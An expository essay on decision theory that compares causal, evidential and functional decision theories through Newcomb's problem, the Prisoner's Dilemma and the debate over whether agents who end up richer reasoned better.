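# Judging a decision procedure by how it fares among agents who do not use it, and the link to Newcomb's problem

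## The question, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs, goals and options. A decision procedure is a rule that takes these and returns a choice. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which give the same choice in nearly all ordinary cases. They give different choices when someone else can predict the choice, or when someone else is making the same choice by much the same reasoning. Some procedures do very well in such cases when everybody uses them, but do worse than a rival procedure once a few people use the rival. Decision theorists disagree about whether that counts against a procedure.

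Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised this worry in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, before the theories it now concerns existed. They wanted a theory of games, that is, of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A solution, they proposed, should specify how each participant is to behave in every situation that might arise. They then answered an objection: if the theory describes rational behaviour, why advise people about situations that only irrational behaviour could bring about? Part of their answer was that chance can put even a perfectly rational community in a bad position. They thought the other part, which concerned people who don't follow the theory, was more fundamental. Suppose a theorist finds a set of rules, each of them optimal provided that everyone else conforms. If some people don't conform and gain by it, and especially if the conformists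 lose by it, then the solution, or at least the motivation for it, is "imperfect and incomplete".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that the amount a player "can get" by behaving rationally should be a minimum, which the player may exceed if others make mistakes. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, meet this standard. A good player can secure a certain amount against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only add to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that these games are not typical of economic life, and they offered the whole passage as a list of what they hoped for from a theory that did not yet exist.

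We can ask the same of decision theories. Suppose agents who follow procedure A do very well among themselves, but do worse than followers of procedure B when the two groups are mixed. Is A then defective? The parallel is inexact, because the 1944 passage treats the non-conformists as irrational by the theory's own standard, whereas between two decision theories the standard itself is in dispute. A decision procedure's recommendations also depend on beliefs about the other agents, so a defender of A can reply that following A never required anyone to act as if the others conformed. How well that reply works depends on the case, and most of the cases derive from Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

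### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. She put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now changes the contents, and you know all of this.

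| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in her. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the figure at 99 percent. At that accuracy, ninety-nine of every hundred one-boxers get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing, for an average of $990,000. Of every hundred two-boxers, ninety-nine get $1,000 and one gets $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000.

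One-boxers end up richer on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If she is right with probability p about either kind of person, one-boxers average 1,000,000p and two-boxers average 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The first amount is larger whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

In each column of the table, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. One act *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and choosing a dominated act looks like giving up money you could have had.

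Dominance is a safe guide, though, only if the states are independent of the act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail her exam, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. She concludes that she should not study, but she has ignored the fact that studying changes her chance of passing. In the textbook's numbers, she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The outcomes are worth 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of −0.6.

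The trouble in Newcomb's problem is that "independent" can mean causally independent or probabilistically independent. Schmidtz and Wright show this by redrawing the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Both tables divide up the possibilities correctly. In the second, the states are probabilistically independent of your act, since the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever you choose. But they depend on it causally, because her prediction is already in place and your choice makes it right or wrong. In the first table, the states are causally independent of your act but not probabilistically independent, because you cannot cause the closed box to be full or empty, but your choice is excellent evidence about which it is.

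### Causal, evidential and logical decision theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. An evidential reasoner weights each outcome by how likely it is given that she performs the act. Writing u(A, S) for the value of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) for the probability of S given A, she maximises

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S),

where the sum runs over all the states.

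Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects she expects to be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists several formulations, which agree in ordinary cases. One of the simplest, from the philosopher David Lewis, divides the possibilities into hypotheses K, each a full account of what her act would and would not influence among the things that matter to her. She then maximises

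U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K).

The agent assigns each hypothesis K a single probability, P(K), and uses it to evaluate every act, whereas in the evidential formula the probability can change with the act.

For the exam, the two formulas give the same answer, because studying is evidence of passing only in that it helps cause it. In Newcomb's problem they give different answers. The evidential reasoner compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. The causal reasoner assigns some probability q to the closed box being full. She values one-boxing at 1,000,000q and two-boxing at 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever q is. If she knows herself well, she expects the closed box to be empty, but she still takes both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent favoured two boxes and 31.2 percent one. Philosophers also disagree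 about what the one-boxers' greater wealth proves.

The third approach is newer. It is a family of theories usually called logical decision theories, which includes timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's display; they agree because both carry out the same computation. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this relation *subjunctive dependence*: several systems compute the same function, so their results match for logical rather than causal reasons. A logical decision theorist regards her own choice as the output of such a function. A causal reasoner imagines changing her physical act and holds fixed everything the act does not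 cause. A logical reasoner instead imagines her procedure returning a different output, and lets everything that depends on that output change too, including the output of any copy of the procedure and any accurate prediction of it. She chooses the output with the best results.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who reasons about her decision procedure concludes that if it returns "one box", the predictor who modelled it has very probably filled the opaque box. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential reasoner, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one box.

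It may look as if she is an evidential reasoner with a longer story. The standard case for telling them apart is the smoking lesion. In this fictional world a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading an evidential reasoner abstains, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A causal reasoner smokes. So does a logical one, because a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, and so nothing about it depends on what her procedure returns. (Defenders of EDT have refined versions that smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares observe that those versions also take both boxes.)

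A serious gap in the approach is that no one has a general method for working out which facts depend on the output of a given procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An exact copy's choice clearly depends on the output of your procedure, but it is far from clear whether the same holds for a stranger who has read some of the same books and reasons roughly as you do. This matters in a mixed field because it contains many strangers.

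### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the second puzzle in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the prison story and the name came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to present the idea to an audience of psychologists. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They play once, they cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own payoff. With the numbers that will serve from here on, the payoffs are these, yours first:

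| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| You defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Your best outcome is to defect while the other player cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection. Your worst is to cooperate while the other player defects.

Defection dominates cooperation because it gets you 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the other player, so two people who follow the dominance argument get 1 each when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are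 the natural solutions of games.

By the 1944 standard of a guaranteed minimum, defecting is better than cooperating because it guarantees at least 1 against any opponent, while cooperating guarantees nothing. But two players who both defect to secure that minimum each forgo 4.

Suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself in the same situation. A causal reasoner assigns some probability q to her copy's cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 5q to her, and defecting is worth 6q + (1 − q), or 5q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of q, just as taking the second box was better by $1,000, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential reasoner notes that her copy will certainly make the same choice she does, so she compares 5 with 1 and cooperates. A logical reasoner treats both choices as outputs of the same procedure, asks which output would be better for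 her, and also cooperates.

The logical reasoner does not cooperate with everyone. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works through the dilemma for an agent who follows TDT. She cooperates with a player she knows also uses TDT. She defects against a player who cooperates no matter what, and also when she has no reason to think the other player's reasoning resembles hers. The dominance argument is sound again in those cases, because the other player's move does not vary with hers. Her good results therefore depend both on who the other players are and on what she knows about them, and it will matter what happens when a single causal reasoner joins a group of agents who cooperate with their own kind.

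### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He first changed the prizes so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or decline it, and if a prisoner declines, the *other* one receives a million. From either prisoner's point of view, three things are then true. I can take the thousand or leave it. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I do. And I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

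Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but the third becomes: I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis relaxed this condition in stages. The prediction need not come beforehand, as long as my choice does not affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that *could* support one. The best such process would be to build a replica of me, put it in a replica of my situation and see what it does. Replicas may be more or less exact, and the easiest kind to find is another human being in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. So "you leave your thousand" is a special case of the Newcomb condition.

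The standard payoffs above match those in his version. Each player can take 1 or decline it, and declining gives the other player 5. If both decline, each gets 5. If both take, each gets 1. If only one takes, that player gets 6.

The replica need not be very accurate for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. If the other player matches her choice with probability s, whichever choice she makes, cooperating is worth 5s to her and defecting is worth 6(1 − s) + s, or 6 − 5s. She therefore cooperates when s is above 0.6. Lewis's general rule puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. Prizes of a thousand and a million give 0.5005, the same figure as before, and prizes of 1 and 5 give 0.6. A player who copied her choice one time in five and otherwise tossed a coin would match it 60 percent of the time, which is exactly the second threshold.

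The probability s differs from the chance that the two of you happen to do the same thing, and a 1985 objection by the philosopher Howard Sobel depends on the difference. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that you will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99 percent sure that the other player will. You can then expect to match about 98 percent of the time, but your choice is no evidence about theirs. If you defected, they would still cooperate with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is 5.95 for defecting and only 4.95 for cooperating, and an evidential reasoner defects. Sobel concluded that some dilemmas between players who are nearly certain to act alike are not Newcomb problems of the corresponding kind. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the example but denies that it counts against Lewis, who had in mind players whose *reasoning* is similar, not players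 who are merely likely to make the same move. That seems right, and it means that even a population with a lot of cooperation may give an evidential or logical reasoner no reason to cooperate.

José Luis Bermúdez raised a different objection in 2013. He argued that the dilemma becomes a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they are replicas of each other, and that with so much confidence they are no longer in a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence, and the threshold of 0.5005 supports this reply. Susan Hurley's objection is harder to answer this way. She pointed out that each prisoner knows the other to be a rational agent with known preferences, and she thought this makes it possible for them to act jointly, which someone facing a predictor cannot do.

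Lewis did not think any of this favoured cooperation. He would have taken the thousand in both problems, however alike the prisoners were and however sure they were of choosing alike, because each is a thousand better off for taking it whatever the other does. His argument, if it holds, shows that the two problems must be answered the same way. Anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and anyone who defects against a twin should also take both boxes.

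The two problems share a structure, but they differ in one way that bears directly on the question from 1944. Newcomb's predictor responds to what you choose, but she need not share your decision theory. She might be a convinced causal reasoner who predicts well, since Yudkowsky and Soares require only that she have an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure. One-boxers therefore collect their million even if nobody else uses their theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual reason to expect the other player to match your choice is that they think as you do. If they follow another theory, that reason may no longer hold, even though the payoffs are the same.

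## Whether the richer agent in Newcomb's problem reasons better

Since a one-boxer's million doesn't depend on anyone else's theory, Newcomb's problem is the simplest place to ask whether an agent who ends up richer has reasoned better. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and philosophers have turned the taunt into an argument. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, it goes like this:

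1. People who take one box end up with $990,000 on average.
2. People who take both boxes end up with $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. The agent knows all this before she chooses.
5. Therefore it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

If the conclusion is true, causal decision theory gives bad advice.

The first three lines are arithmetic, and the fourth is part of the story. The argument compares averages because a single result may be luck. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the debate as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. When Chloe mentions a two-boxer who found the closed box full, Erica answers that he got lucky. She says a person's average winnings will almost certainly come close to the expected figure over enough repetitions. Nobody thinks a lottery winner reasons better than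 the losers, but nobody could have foreseen who would win, whereas anyone can foresee that one-boxers will do well.

The disputed step is the one from line 4 to the conclusion. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend it in a version of the argument quoted in Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024). They hold that if everyone knows that a strategy will do better on average, then playing it is rational, even if CDT implies otherwise.

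### The million that two-boxers never had

Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew a different moral in 1978. They wrote that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis quoted them with approval in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and added that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", so there was no million for two-boxers to take when they made their choices.

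Schwarz's later blog post, also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares the options each person had. A one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, whereas a two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have got nothing by one-boxing. Schwarz thinks practical rationality means making the best of the options you have, which the two-boxer did and the one-boxer did not.

The philosopher James Joyce has a character called Rachel give this reply. She takes the thousand and ends up poorer than Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, but denies that this commits her to anything, because she wishes for Irene's options, and with those options she would still take the thousand. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in an early essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and objects that Rachel envies only Irene's choice. He argues that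 it makes sense to envy people their genes if a predictor rewards genes, but Rachel could have made Irene's choice herself. His advice is to "just do the act you envy". Rachel would answer that refusing the thousand today would not have put a million in her account yesterday.

Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept the point about rewarded irrationality. If a predictor can make any standard of rationality unprofitable, then being poor is no embarrassment to anyone. He tested this by imagining that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave a million exactly when he predicts the choice that is irrational *by the evidential standard*. An evidential reasoner prefers one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. There are three possibilities:

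- The difference is below 0.001. One-boxing is then the evidentially irrational choice, so the predictor rewards it. But in that case the million is nearly certain given one-boxing and nearly ruled out given two-boxing, and the difference is close to 1.
- The difference is above 0.001. Two-boxing is then irrational, the predictor rewards two-boxing, and the difference is close to −1.
- The difference is exactly 0.001. The acts tie, neither is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and the difference is 0.

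Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot do what he announced. By announcing a reward for a choice, he makes that choice good news, and therefore rational by the evidential standard. An evidential reasoner cannot face a predictor who rewards what she considers irrational unless the reward surprises her, whereas a causal reasoner can do so knowingly. Lewis concluded, with regret, that two-boxers accept the moral but one-boxers can consistently deny it, and that the dispute was a standoff.

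### What a fair comparison requires

Greater wealth is sometimes plainly no evidence of better reasoning. Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT may choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT may choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells gives an example closer to Newcomb's problem, called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the day before you choose, an observer looks at your eyes and puts the million in the closed box if she judges them blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the closed box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is a thousand times richer, but Blue could get $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes,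 while Green is already doing as well as Green can.

Both sides can agree that we can learn about people's reasoning from their winnings only if we compare people whose circumstances are alike, apart from their choices and whatever depends on those choices. Comparing Blue with Green is unfair because they differ in eye colour, which does not depend on how many boxes you take.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, the same rule gives two answers. If "depends" means causal dependence, the contents of the closed box belong to the circumstances, and a fair comparison holds them fixed. Two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead, whether the box is full or empty. If it means evidential dependence, the contents may vary with the choice, and one-boxers come out $979,000 ahead. The original argument against CDT requires rejecting the causal reading, and anyone who has done that has already rejected CDT, so the argument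 can't persuade someone who doesn't already accept its conclusion. Schwarz goes further and holds that arguments of this kind always beg the question, including those for his own side. He admits that he can't justify holding the contents fixed in a way his opponents would have to accept.

Wells thinks the causal side has the better explanation of why one-boxers are rich. Suppose the predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property. One-boxers tend to have the property and two-boxers tend to lack it, so the property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes explained Blue's. A one-boxer will say that the cases differ, because the neural property is correlated with her decision, while Blue's eyes are blue whatever Blue decides. Wells will say that the scan is over and nothing the one-boxer does now can change it, which returns them to the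 disagreement about dependence.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to resolve the dispute with an argument from outside decision theory. He calls the causal reply the "opportunity defence", since it rests on the claim that poor two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more. Frankfurt cases come from the debate about free will. Typically, a person does something for her own reasons, but a hidden device would have made her do it if she had been about to do anything else. Advocates of these cases usually say that the device deprives her of alternatives. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't also use the opportunity defence. This may be a problem for many philosophers, but not for a causal theorist who rejects the usual reading of Frankfurt cases.

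*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) uses a short play to show that appeals to common sense don't settle the matter either. Professor Causey, a causal theorist, works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts that you will touch it, it shocks you if you do and gives you a slightly worse shock if you don't. If it predicts that you won't, it never shocks you, and it plays a pleasant melody if you touch it. Touching is better in either case, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while children, cats and first-year students walk past unharmed.

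In the next scene an evidential theorist, Professor Evidentia, prepares to shock a visitor with a stun gun, out of kindness. Last week a device gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would hold back today, and none if it predicted that she would fire. The visitor remembers whether she received the shocks and tries to say so, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. If Evidentia knew what had happened last week, she would see no point in firing, and the device would have predicted that she would hold back. The visitor considers both professors mad. But the two situations have the same structure as each other and as Newcomb's problem, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are wrong. Elga concludes that the details of such stories mislead our intuitions in at least one of the two cases, and that a defender of either theory has to explain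 how.

### The same argument against evidential decision theory

One-boxers face a further difficulty, because evidential reasoners end up poor in other problems. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper, you can see into both boxes before you choose. In the form that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind if you saw that both boxes were full.

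Suppose you can see the million in the second box before you choose. A causal reasoner still takes both boxes. So does an evidential reasoner, because her choice gives her no evidence about the contents of a box she can see into, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories nearly always find the second box empty. Followers of functional decision theory would leave the $1,000, and they nearly always find the million. They can therefore object that evidential reasoners end up poorer.

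Schwarz retells a case from Frank Arntzenius in which causal reasoners can ask evidential reasoners why they aren't rich. You may bet on the Yankees, who win 90 percent of the time, or on the Red Sox, who win the other 10 percent. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if they win and costs $2 if they lose. A bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and costs $1 if they lose. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

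If she tells an evidential reasoner that he will win his bet, he compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox. If she tells him that he will lose, he compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox look better in both cases, so he always bets on them and loses an average of 70 cents a game. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, which gains an average of 70 cents a game.

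Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that we should ask what the agent can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Once she knows that her bet will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. Once she sees an empty box, she can't foresee a million from anything she might do. Schwarz answers that this amounts to judging a rule by its expected payoff at the time of choice, calculated with probabilities conditional on the act. That is the evidential formula, so the argument for EDT now assumes EDT. The original argument, which appealed to who actually gets rich over many repetitions, didn't need that assumption, but it counts against EDT in the baseball case.

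Wells wanted a case in which nobody could complain about unequal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average and paying for it is worth −$2,000, so everyone takes it for free.

He then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor guesses whether you will pay for it. If the box holds the check and she predicts that you will take it free, she turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and she predicts that you will pay, she turns the light off. In the other two cases she tosses a coin to decide. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

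Take a perfectly reliable predictor, and suppose an evidential reasoner looks and finds the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected that, and the only way for the light to be on after such a prediction is for the box to hold the check. Paying therefore means a certain gain of $3,000. If she takes the box free, the predictor expected that, and the chance of a check is two in three, which makes the box worth about $2,667. The same reasoning with the light off gives the second row:

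| Evidential value of | Paying for the box | Taking it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

She would pay for the box in either case. She knows this, and she knows that people who pay lose $2,000 on average, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box free. On average she loses $1,000. A causal reasoner looks at the light, takes the box free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determined what was in the box for both of them, so the evidential reasoner can't blame her losses on the contents. She would have lost nothing if she could have committed herself beforehand to taking the box free, but Wells replies that the causal reasoner can't commit herself either and doesn't need to. He takes the case to refute EDT.

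Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He distinguishes four decision problems that might be drawn from Wells's story and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal reasoners in each. According to Weatherson, part of the complaint is that the two people are in different situations when they decide about the fee, because one expects to follow EDT afterwards and the other expects to follow CDT, which gives them different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson doubts that a defender of the original argument can make this complaint. In Newcomb's problem, too, the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If that kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, the comparison that was supposed to refute CDT is also unfair.

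### Wealth created and wealth held

Two-boxers still need to explain how rationality and money are connected, since hardly anyone thinks they are unconnected. Chloe tries to do this in most of Gallow's dialogue.

She starts from the idea that we should compare people in the same series of situations. Two-boxing would earn more than one-boxing both in the situations a two-boxer can expect to face, where the closed box is usually empty, and in those a one-boxer can expect. By this test, two-boxing is rational and one-boxing isn't.

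Erica counters with a game that has a black door and a white door. A predictor who is right 80 percent of the time puts $100 behind the door she thinks you *won't* open. If you always choose black, you average $20, and white would have averaged $80 in the same situations. If you always choose white, black would have averaged $80. Both choices fail Chloe's test, though one of them must be permissible.

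Chloe next suggests choosing a door at random with set probabilities, and evaluating those probabilities as if the predictor couldn't foresee each draw. Erica answers with a case involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is now 90 percent reliable, expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Chloe's method has her take X seven times in eight, for an average of $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe has to admit that the predictor can foresee her draws, and that she learns nothing from how well she would do in an imaginary world where it couldn't.

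Her last proposal gives up on putting people in the same situations. It asks how much each choice adds to what the world has already supplied. With two options A and B, the wealth that A creates is

W(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)],

where K again ranges over accounts of what the agent's act would and would not influence. In words, you take the situations that a person who chooses A should expect to be in, and ask how much better A does there than B would have done. The rational choice is the one that creates more wealth, or destroys less. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. Each door destroys $60, so either is permissible.

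In the envelope case, the proposal favors the option whose takers end up poorer. A person who takes X can expect $10 where Y would have paid $20, so she destroys $10. A person who takes Y gets $20 where X would have paid $90 on average, so she destroys $70. Chloe must therefore take X and end up with half as much as Erica, who calls this silly. Chloe replies that the world can predictably punish rational people, and that the sign of a person's rationality is how much wealth she creates, not how much she holds. The proposal gives causal theorists a consistent link between reason and riches, but it won't persuade anyone else, because it assumes from the start that what a choice adds should be measured by causal comparison.

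Weatherson uses Gallow's theory to build a further case against EDT, and then argues that such cases prove very little. Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly says "Up" or "Down". Demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has accurately predicted Chooser's plan, then guesses how it landed. If he has learned nothing from the announcement, or it surprises him, he guesses at random. The payoffs to Chooser are these:

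| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says Up. After tails, an evidential reasoner says Down, because she gets 44 from saying Down when Demon expected it, but averages 34 from saying Up when he expected that. Her announcement therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow's theory recommends Up after tails, because Up creates 12 and Down creates 4. A Chooser who follows it says Up every time, so Demon learns nothing from her announcement and has to guess, and she averages 127.

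But the advantage comes mostly from the payoff of 400, which Chooser can get only after heads, when the two theories give the same advice. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, the advice of both theories stays the same, but the evidential reasoner is richer. So which reasoner ends up richer depends on a payoff that has no bearing on the only choice where the theories differ. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use greater wealth as an argument for their theory. He leaves open whether defenders of logical theories can, because those theories don't evaluate each choice only by what can still happen.

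### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) gives the most developed defence of judging decision procedures by their results, and it doesn't rest that defence on the evidential formula. Greene compares decision theorists with pharmacologists, who test a drug by varying the treatment, holding other influences constant and seeing what happens to the patients. Decision theorists can run the same kind of test in thought experiments, but they first have to decide what to vary.

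If you vary the *act* and hold constant everything it doesn't cause, two-boxers are $1,000 richer, whether the boxes are closed or transparent. If you vary the act but hold constant only what is evidentially independent of it, you get EDT's advice, which is to take one box when the closed box hides its contents and both when they are transparent. If you vary the *decision theory*, giving different theories to different agents and letting an accurate predictor examine them, the agents whose theory recommends one-boxing get the million in both versions. In the smoking lesion case, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so agents whose theory recommends smoking do better.

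Greene's account shows how a person can consistently both one-box and smoke, without believing that her choice affects the past. It also answers Rachel, who attributes her poverty to bad luck in what she was offered. Greene supposes that agents have the same goals, equally accurate beliefs, equal ability to calculate and equal luck, and observes that followers of some theories still end up far behind. He finds it odd to think of rationality as another handicap, like ignorance or misfortune. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that defenders of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks of the *correct* theory from her in case she believed them.

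Greene's tests don't determine which variable to test, though, and he accepts that studying acts is appropriate in some contexts. A causal theorist can grant all his results and say that an agent facing the two boxes can still choose an act but can no longer choose a theory. The test also fails in some cases where one-boxers would like to use it. If the predictor predicted your choice before you were born, no theory you adopt can have influenced the prediction, and an experiment comparing such people measures the process that produced them. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate problem. He also finds none of the success-first theories he examines entirely satisfactory, though he thinks functional decision theory might avoid one of their difficulties because it doesn't depend on when the prediction was made.

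### When a problem is fair

Anyone who judges decision theories by their results must exclude some results, such as rewards or punishments given merely for using a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an "alphabetical" decision theory, which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Followers of this terrible rule will prosper if a predictor pays them and punishes everyone else. Greene's example is a demon who kills users of CDT. Counting these deaths against CDT would be like rejecting a flu treatment because someone had poisoned all the patients who received it.

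Defenders of logical theories therefore restrict the test to fair problems. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what agents choose or would choose, not on the procedure that produced the choice. Greene calls this condition "theory-extensionality". Schwarz's dinner fails it because the menu depends on the theory a guest has endorsed. Newcomb's problem meets it because a person who one-boxes out of superstition gets the same million as one who does so after studying decision theory. Greene therefore rejects the claim that the predictor pays for irrationality. The predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, and the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational.

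The condition doesn't mention any theory, and it protects CDT from malicious demons as much as it protects any other theory. But it is weaker than the equal opportunity that Wells asks for, and a causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem meets the condition without giving agents equal opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if agents can't choose which procedure they run, they can choose what they do. The causal theorist agrees that she can choose what she does but denies that she can influence what somebody predicted yesterday. Calling the problem fair doesn't answer that objection, so the condition isn't neutral if its defenders use it to show that winnings in fair problems measure rationality.

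The words "or would choose" also create a problem. A patron might give a million dollars to everyone she predicts would take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb's problem if they had never heard of her. Her gifts depend only on what people would choose, though they go to causal reasoners and not to logical reasoners, which looks much like the dinner. A defender could exclude the patron by counting only choices that people actually face. But that would also exclude the transparent problem, where the predictor acts on what you would do if you saw a full box, even though many people see an empty one. A workable condition has to count some hypothetical choices and exclude others, and it is hard to say which without first deciding which ones a rational agent should care about. This is even harder in games among several agents, since an opponent may respond to your theory as well as to your move.

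### Paying when you could walk away

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, try to avoid the dispute about fairness by looking for cases where an agent loses money although she could have walked away with no loss. They consider such a loss more telling than earning less than the maximum, which can't be a decisive fault because any theory will earn less than some rival in a problem that simply rewards people for using the rival. That kind of problem doesn't produce an avoidable loss, and neither does Newcomb's problem, where the causal reasoner gains $1,000 and would never pay more than that to play.

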